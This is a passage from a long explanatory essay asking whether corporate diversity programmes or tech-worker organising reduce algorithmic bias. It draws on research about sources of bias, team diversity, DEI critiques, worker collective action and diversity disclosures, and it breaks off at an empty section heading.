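# Corporate diversity programmes, worker organising and the reduction of algorithmic bias

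## What algorithmic bias is and what the dispute is about

Algorithmic bias is a systematic difference in a computer system's errors or decisions that disadvantages one group of people. A face-analysis program is biased if it misreads darker-skinned women far more often than lighter-skinned men, and a hiring tool is biased if it ranks women below men who would do the job equally well. A program that makes random mistakes equally often for everyone is inaccurate but not biased in this sense.

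Technology companies have often said that a more diverse workforce will build less biased systems, and many have run programmes to recruit, train and promote people from under-represented groups. Critics reply that these programmes do not change technical decisions. Some add that organised pressure from employees is what changes them.

Three outcomes are easily confused but can change independently: who a company employs and on what terms, which products it builds or sells, and how much bias is measured in its systems. In November 2018 about 20,000 Google employees walked out over sexual harassment and inequity at the company. *Discriminating Systems* (West, Whittaker and Crawford, 2019) recounts that Google then stopped forcing full-time staff to take harassment claims to private arbitration. This changed the terms of employment but did not change any product. In June 2020 Amazon suspended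 police use of its face-recognition software, Rekognition, for a year. *Tech Worker Organizing for Power and Accountability* (Boag, Suresh and colleagues, 2022) traces the preceding years of pressure from researchers, civil-rights groups and some Amazon staff. The suspension changed who could use the software but not its error rates. A company could also close an error gap by buying better data, without hiring anyone.

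Measured bias is the size of the gap between groups on a stated test, so a claim that bias fell means little unless the test is named. Demographic parity, a common test, requires that a system's predictions be unrelated to group membership. Equality of opportunity requires that the system select qualified people at the same rate in each group. Suppose 60 per cent of one group of applicants and 30 per cent of another are qualified. A system that selects exactly those people satisfies equality of opportunity but violates demographic parity.

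### Where bias enters

A machine-learning system learns a rule from examples, its training data. Each example pairs facts about a case with a label, the answer the system should learn to give. In *A Framework for Understanding Unintended Consequences of Machine Learning*, Suresh and Guttag (2019) trace this process from data collection to the system's use and identify six points where harm can enter. These points fall into four broader groups: the choice of what to predict, the training data, the system's design and its use.

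The choice of what to predict causes problems because nobody has recorded the outcome the builders care about, so they use a proxy. For example, police files record arrests rather than crimes. Where police patrol minority neighbourhoods more heavily, the same conduct leads to more arrests, so a model that predicts arrest overestimates the risk posed by people who live there.

Training data can underrepresent some groups of people. About 45 per cent of the pictures in ImageNet, a widely used collection of 1.2 million labelled images, came from the United States, compared with 1 per cent from China and 2.1 per cent from India. Systems trained on it did worse at recognising a bridegroom in photographs from Pakistan or India. Accurate data can also cause harm, because the world they record is unequal. In 2018 women ran 5 per cent of the Fortune 500 companies. Better sampling cannot settle whether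 an image search for "CEO" should return 5 per cent women, because that is a question about values.

The design stage includes, for instance, the decision to fit a single model to groups that differ. Levels of HbA1c, a blood measure that doctors use to diagnose and monitor diabetes, vary in complicated ways with ethnicity and sex, so one model for all patients may suit none of them especially well. *Bias in Automated Speaker Recognition* (2022) summarises a later version of the framework, which adds modelling choices that widen differences in performance between groups as another source of bias at this stage. The design stage also includes testing. Darker-skinned women made up 7.4 per cent of the faces in one standard test set and 4.4 per cent in another, so a program could have got all of these women wrong and still scored above 92 per cent on either set.

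Bias in use arises when people use a system for a purpose its builders did not intend. For example, courts have used scores meant to predict reoffending to help set the length of sentences. *ECHO* (2025), a more recent paper on the same sources of bias, cites the shift from using a system to assist human decisions to letting it decide alone.

The source of a bias matters to the dispute because a remedy for one source often does nothing for another. Suresh and Guttag imagine an engineer whose smile detector misses women's smiles more often than men's. She collects more pictures of women and the detector improves. Her colleague is building a model that predicts how suitable job candidates are from ratings that people gave them, and it underrates women. He follows her example and collects many more women's records, but the model doesn't improve because he has misdiagnosed the problem, which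 lies in the ratings.

### A worked example: sample selection bias

Sample selection bias is distortion that arises when some kinds of cases are more likely than others to enter the training data. For example, two groups, A and B, might each have 100 people, of whom 50 would score 40 on a maths test and 50 would score 60. Both groups would therefore average 50. An employer wants to predict scores but has records for only some of these people. The records include all of A's high scorers and half of its low scorers, perhaps because A's low scorers seldom applied. They include all of B's low scorers and half of its high scorers.

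In the sample, A's average is (50 × 60 + 25 × 40) / 75, or 53.3. B's is (25 × 60 + 50 × 40) / 75, or 46.7. The data show a gap of 6.7 points between two identical groups. Any programmer who fits a model to these records in the usual way, by minimising squared error, and uses only group membership will predict 53.3 for everyone in A and 46.7 for everyone in B, whatever the programmer thinks of the two groups. If the employer interviews everyone with a predicted score above 50, it will interview everyone in A and no one in B.

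Several obvious checks miss the fault. Each group has 75 records, so the data look balanced when counted. Collecting ten times as many records in the same way would produce the same gap. The model also looks right when tested on records held back from the sample, because those records contain the gap too. Deleting the group column works in this toy case, but real records usually contain other facts, such as a postcode or a school, that track group membership closely enough to bring some of the gap back. The false gap also looks the same as a real one. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) notes that unrepresentative data can create spurious links between group and outcome that closely resemble those left by real historical inequality.

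Counting the under-sampled people twice removes the gap. A's average becomes (50 × 60 + 2 × 25 × 40) / 100, which is 50, and B's is also 50. The general rule is to weight each record by one divided by its chance of getting into the sample, which was a half for the under-sampled people. The weights can't be worked out from the file alone, so somebody has to know, or find out, who is missing.

The make-up of a team could plausibly matter here. A colleague from group B might know why B's strong candidates never show up in the records, though one who doesn't know will fit the same model as everyone else. *Biased Programmers?* (Cowgill, Dell'Acqua and colleagues, 2020) reports a field experiment on about 400 engineers that bears on which of these is closer to the truth.

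### What the programmes and the organising consist of

A diversity programme usually starts from a diversity statement, in which the company commits itself to diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI). The company builds on this with training, targets for hiring and promotion, audits that look for pay gaps, and employee resource groups, which are officially recognised staff networks for people who share an identity or experience. An international standard from 2021, ISO 30415, divides such work into governance, human resources, suppliers and product delivery, according to *The Tech DEI Backlash* (Hyrynsalmi, Sánchez-Gordón and colleagues, 2025). The paper was written as several of the largest software companies were cutting or relabelling their programmes. Only product delivery concerns what a company makes, so a programme can be large and sincere without involving any work on the company's models.

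Worker organising means employees building the capacity to act together. The mildest form is the petition or open letter, which shows management how many people object. Employees can also refuse a particular piece of work, or stop work altogether in a walkout or strike. A union makes the capacity to act together permanent and, with majority support, can bargain for a binding contract. Under US law, a minority union, which represents less than a majority of the workplace, cannot do that. Workers have also backed shareholder resolutions and gone to court. Boag and colleagues borrow a distinction from the labour organiser Jane McAlevey between mobilising people who already agree and organising, which brings in people who do not yet agree. McAlevey thinks that only organising wins expensive demands.

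Much worker organising has nothing to do with bias. A union drive over pay, for example, may never affect the company's products. Sum, Konvicka and colleagues (2025) interviewed 44 tech worker-organisers in the United States and describe a movement concerned with both working conditions and employers' unethical practices.

Diversity programmes and worker organising also overlap more than the argument implies, because a staff network that a company lists among its diversity achievements can also be where a protest starts. Boag and colleagues trace the employee resource group to Black workers at Xerox who formed a caucus to fight racist practices in the company. In 2019, members of Google's LGBT group organised a petition over how YouTube, which Google owns, moderated content affecting LGBTQ people.

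### Two chains of cause

For a diversity programme to reduce algorithmic bias, it must change who works at the company, those people must notice problems that others would have missed, they must have the authority to act on them, and their action must lower measured bias. If any of these steps fails, the programme may still do good in other ways, but it will not reduce algorithmic bias.

Even the first link depends on what "more diverse" means. *Diversity in Sociotechnical Machine Learning Systems* (Fazelpour and De-Arteaga, 2021) compares two teams. One draws 60 per cent of its members from a society's dominant group and none from a group long excluded from power, while the other has those two shares reversed. A standard index that rewards an even spread across groups gives both teams the same score. A company could therefore raise its score without hiring from the group its systems treat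 worst.

In theory, diversity programmes seem most likely to fail to reduce bias because the staff they bring in lack authority over the system. Fazelpour and De-Arteaga point out that the people who decide what a system should predict are often not the people who build it. US state governments, for example, choose the goal of tools that predict reoffending and hire outside firms to develop them, so the firms' engineers don't choose what the tools predict, however diverse they are. Fazelpour and De-Arteaga also review research on teams in general, which finds that diversity is more likely to improve a group's work where members share power fairly equally and leaders support people from marginalised groups. They warn that where those conditions are missing, adding people and waiting for results may just set the new members up to fail.

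The organising chain is shorter: workers organise, management concedes, and the concession changes the system. Whether management concedes depends on how much it would lose by agreeing and what the workers can withhold. McAlevey's rule is "High concession costs require high power." AI specialists may have more power than most employees because they are hard to replace. *AI Workers, Geopolitics, and Algorithmic Collective Action* (2025) cites the researcher Haydn Belfield's view that the scarcity of their talent and a shared culture have helped their activism.

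People who credit organising with reducing bias often don't show that a company's concession changed the system itself. Dropping a military contract or halting sales to the police changes where a system is used. A concession can lower measured bias only if it changes the label, the data, the model or the tests. Halting sales can be just as valuable, since someone whom the police would have misidentified is better off with the system gone than with its error rate halved. But it isn't evidence that organising makes systems less biased.

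No single kind of evidence covers either chain from end to end.

| Link | Evidence that bears on it |
|---|---|
| The programme changes who works there | Company documents and workforce records |
| Those people notice problems | Experiments on programmers and on people who label data |
| They have authority to act | Interviews with employees; histories of deployed systems |
| Their action lowers measured bias | Experiments; audits of a system before and after a change |
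| Workers combine | Archives of collective action; interviews |
| Management concedes | Case histories, archives and comparisons of incidents |
| The concession changes the system | Comparisons of AI harms at work; repeated audits |

An experiment that asks programmers to each write a whole model gives them authority that an employee might lack, so a good result would still leave the third link unresolved. The main archive of tech workers' collective action, which Boag and colleagues use, comes mostly from searches of English-language news. Campaigns that ended before a reporter heard of them are probably missing, which is another case of sample selection bias.

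### Three positions

The dispute is about three claims: that a more diverse workforce builds less biased systems, that companies' existing diversity programmes do not reduce bias, and that worker organising does.

The first two views are compatible, and West and colleagues hold something close to both. They call discrimination in the workforce and discrimination in AI systems two versions of the same problem, and say that tackling either requires tackling the other. Yet they find that years of corporate attention to the "pipeline" of candidates from school to industry brought no substantial progress. They also leave open whether diversifying the staff would be enough, though their recommendations suggest some doubt. Eight concern pay, hiring and promotion, while a separate four address bias in the systems themselves through measures such as transparency and independent auditing, which do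 not depend on who works at the company.

Support for organising often comes from people who have given up on diversity programmes. *The State of AI Ethics Report (Volume 4)* (2021) summarises an essay that Alex Hanna and Meredith Whittaker wrote after Google dismissed the AI ethics researcher Timnit Gebru. They suggest, among other things, that AI workers with scarce skills form unions. But if diversity programmes fail to reduce bias, it doesn't follow that unions would succeed. Bias could instead fall mainly because outsiders publish audits or because a law requires testing, or it could fail to fall at all. An undated personal essay, *diversity and inclusion is the new opium of the masses*, flatly rejects corporate diversity efforts, but its author proposes breaking with the profit motive and with the concentration of technological power in a few corporations, which is a much larger demand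 than a union contract.

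## The arguments for diversity, against corporate programmes and for organising

### The case for diverse teams

The claim that diverse teams build less biased systems rests on three premises:

1. People from different backgrounds know different things, or make a group examine what it knows more carefully.
2. Building an AI system involves decisions that this knowledge or care would change.
3. The people who supply it have a say in those decisions.

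Fazelpour and De-Arteaga explain how the first premise could be true. Nobody knows everything a hard task requires, and people who have led similar lives tend to have the same gaps in their knowledge, so a mixed group should have fewer gaps. They call this the cognitive pathway. It works only if people's different backgrounds give them different knowledge relevant to the task. Someone who grew up speaking a minority dialect may know which of its words are insults, which helps in building a hate-speech filter but not in making a database run faster. The task must also leave room for judgement, because the extra knowledge cannot affect the work if every step is fixed in advance.

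Some support for this pathway comes from computer simulations. In 2004 Lu Hong and Scott Page found that randomly chosen, and therefore varied, groups of simulated problem-solvers beat groups of the best individuals. But *A feeling for the algorithm* (Stinson and Vlaad, 2024), a philosophical defence of diversity in AI, reports later simulations in which groups of the best individuals sometimes won, once their skill carried over from one problem to related ones.

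A mixed group can do better even when its members all know the same things. People tend to assume that colleagues who resemble them also think like them, so they leave out facts they think everyone knows. They hesitate to disagree with their own group and are too quick to believe what its members tell them. In a mixed group, people expect differences, so they share more information and check more of what they hear. Fazelpour and De-Arteaga call this the information elaboration pathway. It works only if people talk to one another and have some idea of who they are talking to.

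The greater care has drawbacks. Fazelpour and De-Arteaga review research in which mixed groups got more answers right but felt less comfortable and less certain. Such groups may also take longer to agree. A manager who judges teams by how smoothly they run could therefore break up the better ones. The newcomers may also not get credit for their ideas. A study of three decades of US doctoral dissertations found that students from under-represented groups were more likely to produce novel work, but that other scholars discounted it and it led less often to an academic post.

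Both pathways can have the most effect during problem formulation, when people decide what a system should predict. One US health-care algorithm estimated how much care patients needed from how much their care had cost. Black patients had less access to care, so their care cost less and the algorithm underestimated their needs. Someone who knew those patients' circumstances might have questioned using cost as the measure. But teams make such choices through discussion, so they have to draw out members who would otherwise keep quiet.

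Engineers have less room for judgement at the design stage when others have already made many of the decisions. Cowgill and colleagues' field experiment found no evidence that women or minority engineers wrote less biased code. But the engineers worked alone, and the researchers had chosen what to predict and how to score the predictions, and had disguised the names of the variables. Fazelpour and De-Arteaga point out that these conditions closed the information elaboration pathway and nearly closed the cognitive pathway. The result therefore doesn't show that mixed teams would make no difference. Fazelpour and De-Arteaga also concede, however, that many real engineering jobs look like the experiment. This is a serious problem for diversity programmes, since a company that hires a more varied set of engineers into such jobs should expect little change in its systems.

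Once a system is in use, its effects depend on the people who act on its advice. In an online experiment on predicting reoffending, the decision-maker's gender affected the predictions. In Kentucky, judges were more likely to override a risk score and impose harsher bail terms in counties with larger Black populations. The company that built the score doesn't employ the judges, so its diversity programme can't reach them.

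Reviews that pool many studies of teams find that diversity's effect on performance ranges from positive to slightly negative, so the first premise is true of some teams and tasks but not others. The third premise is weaker still, because a company can hire people without giving them any say over what a system predicts or how it is tested. Even a team with full authority may disagree about what counts as less biased, since some measures of fairness conflict.

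Stinson and Vlaad try to strengthen the case by specifying more precisely what diverse colleagues contribute. They start with a video that spread on Twitter in 2017, in which an automatic soap dispenser responds to a white man's hand but not to a Black man's. Many viewers concluded that a dark-skinned engineer would have caught the fault. This is plausible, because computer-vision researchers often test their programs on themselves. The three most cited papers on face recognition all include their authors' faces among the test images. But, as other viewers replied, anyone who thought of testing the dispenser on darker skin would also have caught the fault. Stinson and Vlaad agree that representation alone is a weak argument, because most AI doesn't process images of people, no team can include a member of every group, and a lone representative without allies or power changes little.

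An alternative proposal is that groups can develop emergent expertise, which is knowledge that no member had alone. This requires some members with technical skill and some with standpoint expertise, the knowledge people gain by living in a particular social position and reflecting on it. Belonging to a social group doesn't automatically confer standpoint expertise. There must also be members with some of both kinds of expertise, and the two sides must talk to each other. Meeting these conditions doesn't guarantee that new knowledge will emerge.

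Their main example is AIDS research in the late 1980s. Activists, many of them gay men, learned the medical vocabulary and joined the researchers' debates. Researchers had been designing drug trials around tightly controlled variables, but at the activists' insistence they developed a more pragmatic kind of trial that put getting treatments to patients first. This required both the activists' knowledge of the epidemic in gay communities and the doctors' knowledge of medicine.

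This is good evidence that outsiders' knowledge can improve technical work, but poor evidence for hiring. The activists were an organised movement that pushed its way into the discussion from outside. Another of Stinson and Vlaad's examples, the body scanners at US airports, has the same weakness as evidence for hiring. An officer presses a pink or a blue button, and the machine compares the traveller with a female or a male model, so it often flags trans people whichever button the officer chooses. Trans travellers worked out the pattern by comparing their experiences. A scanner company could have learned of it by consulting them, and it could have hired trans engineers without asking them about scanners. Stinson and Vlaad do want companies to recruit technically skilled people from a wider range of social positions, but they set aside how to change company policy and accept that those in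 charge may have financial reasons to resist.

### The case against corporate programmes

Critics of corporate programmes argue that bias and exclusion both come from who holds power in a company, and that the programmes reduce neither because they don't shift power. West and colleagues make the most careful version of this argument. They reject the "pipeline" remedy, which treats a shortage of qualified candidates as the problem, but they still want companies to diversify because they see biased systems and discriminatory workplaces as one problem.

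They object that pipeline research studies the wrong people. Most of it surveys students about why women avoid or leave computing, and companies then cite the answers to explain their own staffing. In 2016 Facebook's chief diversity officer wrote that representation in technology would depend on what people could learn in public schools. That year 91 other large Silicon Valley companies hired higher percentages of Black, Latino and multiracial employees than Facebook did, so a shortage of candidates can't be the whole explanation. Companies also did little to widen the pipeline. In 2017, 32 leading technology companies gave about $500 million to charitable causes, of which $335,000 went to programmes for women and girls of colour.

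Changing an institution's rules can achieve more. Carnegie Mellon University stopped requiring applicants to its computer science course to have programming experience and looked for leadership experience instead. The number of women who enrolled rose sharply, and students' grades and test scores did not fall.

West and colleagues have better evidence that pipeline programmes failed than that a company must diversify to reduce bias. They describe discriminatory workplaces and discriminatory products at the same companies and call the connection a feedback loop. But the large AI companies all had similar workforces in 2019, so there was no diverse company to compare them with. A company can also fix some biases with the staff it has, as the engineer does in Suresh and Guttag's smile detector example.

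The claim is more convincing when the question is whether to build a system at all. West and colleagues quote the writer Zoé Samudzi, who denies that it is progress to make Black people "equally visible" to software that the police will use against them. Closing the error gap completely would not answer that objection, because it concerns which products companies build.

Sara Ahmed, who studied diversity workers in universities, offers an explanation of how an institution can talk a lot about diversity and change little. She calls many institutional commitments "non-performative" because they don't bring about what they name. Saying "I promise" makes a promise, but a university or company doesn't include anyone by declaring itself inclusive. It can still point to the declaration as proof that it is dealing with the problem. West and colleagues connect this with a memo by Mark Luckie, a former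 Facebook employee, who observed that some of the company's buildings had more "Black Lives Matter" posters than Black people. Stinson and Vlaad take up another of Ahmed's observations, that marketing departments have replaced talk of equal opportunity and antiracism with a "business case" for diversity. If profit is a company's only reason for a programme, it has no reason to keep the programme when dropping it would be more profitable.

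Ahmed's idea fits statements and codes of ethics better than it fits hiring targets or pay audits, which do change something if a company acts on them. It also applies to some of what employees win by protesting, such as the AI principles Google published in June 2018 after months of internal protest over Project Maven, a Pentagon AI programme. Whether those principles changed any system depended on who enforced them.

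In *Hacking Diversity in Tech*, Dunbar-Hester argues that the concept of diversity is itself flawed. Companies treat diversity as something that individuals have, so they try to move more "diverse" individuals into good jobs without asking why jobs differ so much. The industry already employs a very diverse workforce if one counts the cobalt miners in the Democratic Republic of Congo, the women who assemble phones in China and the cleaners on Facebook's campus. Dunbar-Hester considers calls for diversity incomplete rather than bad, and would prefer a conversation about justice. Her argument about pay and status is strong, but it gives little reason to expect that fairer jobs would make a model's errors more equal. She also doubts that recruiting diverse staff to build surveillance systems would change much, which is again a point about products.

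Jean Linis-Dinco goes furthest, in *diversity and inclusion is the new opium of the masses*. Linis-Dinco calls better representation in technology "crucial", but diverse hiring without restructuring "nothing but a cosmetic change", and wants workers to control their workplaces democratically and share the profits. The argument assumes that a profit-seeking company can only turn diversity into a brand. That is too strong, because a company can lose customers and reputation over biased products, and may fix them for that reason alone. Linis-Dinco also gives no reason to think that engineers who miss a bias now would notice it if they ran the workplace.

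Of these critics, only West and colleagues propose a direct way to find out whether a system has become less biased. They call for independent auditing.

### The case for organising

The argument for organising is that employees often learn of harms before outsiders do, that management has reasons to ignore some of those harms, and that employees who act together can make ignoring them worse for the company than fixing them. If all of this is true, organising should get some harms fixed that would otherwise persist. West and colleagues say worker-led efforts are "showing promise", though Whittaker, one of those colleagues, helped organise the Google walkout.

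Nedzhvetskaya and Tan (2024), in *The Role of Workers in AI Ethics and Governance*, a chapter that first circulated in 2021, set out how a report of harm moves through a company. They divide the process into three steps:

1. **Identification.** An employee notices a harm in the course of ordinary work, or responsible-AI staff find it in an audit.
2. **Governance decision.** Management decides whether it counts as a harm and whether an existing policy covers it.
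3. **Response.** If everyone agrees, engineers change the product or data workers redo the labels. If not, employees can drop the matter, go public alone or act collectively.

Management controls the governance decision, so it can block a report that threatens a profitable product. British Uber drivers, for example, complained individually that an algorithm had dismissed them unfairly, and the company didn't accept that it had harmed them. In 2020 they brought more than a thousand cases together in a Dutch court. If management overrules the professional judgement of responsible-AI staff, Nedzhvetskaya and Tan say, those staff can press the point only as other employees do.

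Workers also need a reason to have a say, and Nedzhvetskaya and Tan find three in past protests. Some workers are subject to the system. Food-delivery riders in China have shown that their apps send them the wrong way down one-way streets to save time. Others claim control over the product of their labour, as Microsoft employees did in 2018 when they asked the company not to bid for a military cloud-computing contract. Still others claim close knowledge of the system. In 1986 a group of computer scientists, including 14 AT&T employees, wrote to President Reagan that the software for his planned missile defence would contain too many errors to be safe.

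Of the three grounds, workers' close knowledge is the most relevant to algorithmic bias, because the person who assembled the training data may be the only one who knows who is missing from it. But a single employee can claim such knowledge without a union. The other two grounds show that workers have a stake in the decision, but not that they would make a better one.

The model explains why employees protest, but it gives much less reason to believe that protest repairs systems. Nedzhvetskaya and Tan built it from 25 collective actions over AI that the press reported between 2010 and 2020, so it leaves out harms that a company fixed quietly after a private complaint. They also define harms as the results of unsettled questions about safety and fairness in systems that work reliably, and exclude technical failures. A gap in error rates that everyone agrees is a fault falls outside that definition,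 or at least at its edge. A later comparison of 71 incidents of AI harm at work gives better evidence on whether workers get such harms fixed.

Jane McAlevey's rule is that workers need a lot of power to win expensive concessions. Boag and colleagues apply it to technology companies, where it suggests that protests should succeed when workers have enough power for what they demand. In February 2019, 290 Microsoft employees signed a letter asking the company to cancel a $479 million contract to supply the US Army with weapons technology. Microsoft had more than 130,000 staff, so about one in 450 had backed this expensive demand. A small group can still have a lot of power if the company can't easily replace its members. In June 2018, nine influential engineers at Google refused to build a security feature that would have helped the company win military contracts.

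The rule weakens the claim that organising reduces bias, because many biases are fairly cheap to fix, by collecting more data or reweighting the data a company already has. An embarrassing news story may be enough to make the company fix these, and organising then adds little. Employees need power most when a demand threatens revenue, and such demands are often about what the company sells. Ten of the 25 actions that Nedzhvetskaya and Tan studied were protests against particular contracts. Organising could still be decisive where a bias is expensive to fix, for example where the label itself is at fault and the proper remedy is to withdraw the product.

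Supporters of organising also argue that the alternatives are worse. *AI Workers, Geopolitics, and Algorithmic Collective Action* points out that governments often have more to gain from relying on powerful companies than from constraining them, and so regulate AI unevenly. This is a reason to want some other check on companies, but it doesn't show that employees would be a good one.

### Whose interests organised employees represent

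A union represents employees, but most of the people whom a biased system harms are job applicants, patients, defendants or customers. Even when some employees belong to the affected group, they may be few. In a union of 1,000 engineers, 40 might belong to a group that the company's product misreads, which is 4 per cent, the same share that Black employees made up of Facebook's workforce in 2018. If the members vote on what to bargain for, the 40 need 461 colleagues to form a majority for retesting the product over, say, a pay rise for all 1,000.

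The workers who suffer most from AI systems also tend to have the least power. Nedzhvetskaya and Tan distinguish the designers who build AI from the "trainers" who label its data, fill in where it fails or take orders from it. Trainers are more likely to be harmed, and designers are usually harder to replace. This difference in power can affect who benefits from organising. The organisers of the Google walkout deliberately put the needs of temporary and contract workers at the centre, but Google stopped forcing harassment claims into private arbitration only for full-time staff. It later promised better pay and benefits to some temporary and contract workers.

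One reply is that people act for others as well as themselves. Dunbar-Hester recounts that Amazon engineers called in sick in the spring of 2020 to support striking warehouse workers. Another reply is that managers don't represent the people harmed either, so giving employees influence would help if they did better than managers. A small group with scarce skills may not need a majority. *The Future of Tech Labor* (2025) quotes an organiser who values minority unions, even though they can't bargain, because they bring the experience of labour conflict into large technology companies. These replies show that organised employees can take up outsiders' interests, though nothing in a union's structure requires them to.

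Union history supports both sides. In 1941 a railway firemen's union that didn't admit Black members negotiated an agreement restricting the jobs open to Black firemen in the American South, although it was legally their bargaining representative too. In the same year A. Philip Randolph, who led the mostly Black union of sleeping-car porters, threatened a march on Washington, and President Roosevelt banned racial discrimination in the defence industries. The US Supreme Court ruled in the firemen's case, *Steele v. Louisville & Nashville Railroad* (1944), that a union must fairly represent every worker in its bargaining unit, including those it won't admit. That duty protects a minority among the workers but doesn't extend to members of the public whom the company's software misidentifies.

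Employees who oppose diversity efforts can use the same tools. In 2017 James Damore, a Google engineer, circulated a memo that partly attributed the shortage of women in technology to biology. After Google dismissed him, he complained unsuccessfully to the National Labor Relations Board, the US agency that protects workers' right to act together. Even people who broadly agree have to negotiate in order to act together. *Weaving Privacy and Power* (2022), a study of labour organisers in the US technology industry, describes collectives that have to reconcile their members' different perspectives and constraints, much as a diverse team must.

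Finally, organising over bias may depend on diversity, the remedy it is supposed to replace. Nedzhvetskaya and Tan report that many leaders of collective action in technology have been women, people of colour or LGBTQ. If a more uniform workforce would protest less about bias, hiring a diverse one is an early step towards organising. The organisers of the Google walkout evidently saw no conflict between the two, since they asked for the chief diversity officer to report directly to the chief executive. Partnership on AI's *Opportunities for Impact*, a set of recommendations on AI in the workplace, likewise advises companies to recruit and keep diverse AI staff and to include workers in writing their AI principles.

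The evidence for this dependence is weak, because a list of people who led protests can't show how often a less diverse workforce would have protested. Leading a protest is also risky. Amazon dismissed Emily Cunningham and Maren Costa after they publicly criticised its environmental practices and its handling of Covid-19. If protest leaders are often people whom diversity programmes aim to recruit, retaliation drives out some of the people those programmes brought in.

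Nedzhvetskaya and Tan argue that channels for dissent can't work properly while a single company controls them, and that outside arbitrators should help set and enforce the terms. In their account, collective action matters most where no such arbitrator exists. They don't claim that employees should have the final say.

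## What company documents and workforce records show

A diversity programme has to change who builds AI or who makes the decisions about it before it can reduce algorithmic bias. Large US employers report the race and sex of their staff to the government every year, so researchers can check whether the programmes make that change. Company documents are weaker evidence, but they show what companies think diversity has to do with AI.

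### What companies mean by diversity in AI

Chi, Lurie and Mulligan (2021), in *Reconfiguring Diversity and Inclusion for AI Ethics*, studied documents published by Google, Microsoft and Salesforce, which all sell tools that other businesses use to build AI systems. They searched for each company's writing on AI ethics, followed the links from the first page of results, and selected 46 documents that mentioned diversity, equity, inclusion, civil rights law or human rights. These ranged from statements of principle to tutorials and product manuals. The researchers wanted to include Amazon but found too little to study. They read the documents closely rather than counting, so their findings are interpretations, but the paper quotes enough for readers to check most of them.

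In these documents, "diverse" can describe a dataset or a list of test cases as well as a workforce. The word "equity" mostly disappears, often replaced by "fairness". Equity means no systematic disparities between groups, whereas fairness can mean many things, including applying the same procedure to everyone. In an explainer on competing definitions of fairness, Google says there is "no right answer" about which is fairest.

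The companies also replace legal categories with traits that engineers can measure more easily. Google advises customers not to build an image classifier for race and suggests skin tone instead. That makes sense for a camera, but a model that screens loan applications doesn't process images of faces, and the law that applies to it is about race. In another guide, Google discusses an app whose users in one region keep rejecting meat dishes at a certain time of year for religious reasons. It classes this as a "context error" and proposes using location data. The fix might well work, and it doesn't require the company to employ anyone who observes the custom.

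The companies mostly present diversity as a way to build better products, reach more markets and win customers' trust, and rarely as a way to protect civil rights.

The companies leave it to customers to decide whom to protect. Microsoft's Fairlearn, a toolkit for comparing a model's performance across groups, lets customers choose which "sensitive features" to check. Microsoft says it avoids the legal term "protected attributes" because it wants the toolkit to cover more situations than the law does, which could protect more people. But if a lender checks its model for a gap between men and women, finds none and never checks by race, the toolkit has worked as designed and Microsoft doesn't have to answer for the omission. Chi and colleagues say that such companies allocate ethical responsibility rather than take it on themselves.

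The companies can reasonably argue that the maker of a general-purpose tool often can't know how customers will use it. Chi and colleagues partly accept this, and they think engineers need guidance they can act on. But they object that the documents don't connect engineers with anyone else who might help. None of the documents refers to the company's wider DEI programme, and few mention civil rights law. A company can therefore report progress on diversity in AI while its workforce stays the same.

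That is a fair criticism of the companies' commitment to diversity, but less clearly of their systems. In Suresh and Guttag's smile detector example, the system needed more varied data. If anything, the documents count against the claim that reducing bias requires a diverse workforce, because the companies present a varied team as one of several options and leave the choice to the customer. The documents can't show what the companies' own engineers do.

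### How civil rights became diversity management

Chi and colleagues compare this with an earlier change in how companies wrote about discrimination. In 2001 the sociologists Lauren Edelman, Sally Riggs Fuller and Iona Mara-Drita described a "managerialization of law", in which managers turn a legal duty into a business goal. The duty here came from the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which banned discrimination at work. Kalev and Dobbin (2024) recount in *Retooling Career Systems to Fight Workplace Bias* that the Reagan administration rolled back civil rights regulation in the 1980s. Trainers who expected affirmative action law to end began to sell their services on business grounds instead. They argued that women and people of colour would soon be the backbone of the workforce, so companies would have to fight discrimination to prosper.

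Management writers then broadened diversity beyond race and sex to include lifestyle, ways of thinking, dress and the part of the country a person came from. Edelman argued that a public commitment to hiring Black Americans had given way to a commitment to diversity, which almost everyone approves of and which does little for equality at work.

In the final step, judges and regulators who are unsure what the law requires may accept a company's own policies as evidence that it complies. Chi and colleagues think the same could happen with AI if regulators come to treat the use of a fairness toolkit as proof that a system is fair.

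Some employees have adopted the wider definition. *Tech Talk*, an article in the sociology magazine *Contexts*, describes Sigrid Luhr's interviews with 50 tech workers in the San Francisco Bay Area. Many agreed that the industry had a diversity problem but thought their own company was "better than most". One called his workplace "surprisingly diverse", partly because it employed people from Chicago, the Midwest and New York and not just from Stanford. Others cited their company's efforts or compared it with Uber, which was in the news for sexism at the time. Fifty interviews can't show how common these views are. But if a programme convinces employees that their company is already doing well, they have less reason to press it to do more, which would also weaken organising.

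### What firms say and whom they employ

In a much larger study, *Diversity Washing*, Baker, Larcker and colleagues (2024) compared how much companies discussed diversity with how diverse their workforces were, covering nearly all US public companies from 2008 to 2021. For each company and year, they counted the DEI terms in its main filings to the financial regulator. They took the make-up of its US staff from Revelio Labs, a data firm that collects online profiles and estimates race and gender from names and locations.

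Over the period, the average number of DEI terms in company filings rose about fivefold, while the average workforce became only slightly more diverse. Companies with more women and non-white employees talked about diversity a little more than others, but workforce diversity explained less than 1 per cent of the variation in how much companies discussed it. The top fifth of companies for DEI talk included 17 per cent of the least diverse fifth and 20 per cent of the most diverse fifth.

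Baker and colleagues call a company a "diversity washer" if it ranks higher for DEI talk than for actual diversity. The ranking method puts about half of all companies in this group, so the label alone doesn't prove dishonesty. The researchers also tested whether these companies talked about diversity because they had few diverse employees and sincerely meant to hire more. They found that the washers went on to hire fewer women and non-white people than other companies did, even into junior jobs. The washers' odds of a penalty for discrimination in a given year were also about 38 per cent higher, yet they got better scores from agencies that rate companies' social and environmental records.

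Many of the results lose statistical significance when the researchers compare each company only with itself in other years. The study shows that companies that talk a lot about diversity relative to how diverse they are differ from other companies, but not that a company's hiring gets worse after it starts to talk more. The measure of diversity is also crude. It counts everyone who is female or non-white, so a software company with many Asian men and almost no Black engineers could score well.

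Few companies publish numerical diversity targets, which would be easier to check than general statements. Columbia Business School describes research in which shareholders did not react significantly when companies disclosed such targets. According to HR Grapevine's *Lip service* (2025), accounting researchers at four US universities found that companies recruited more diverse staff after a public controversy over DEI, but that the change was economically small.

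### Which programmes changed who became a manager

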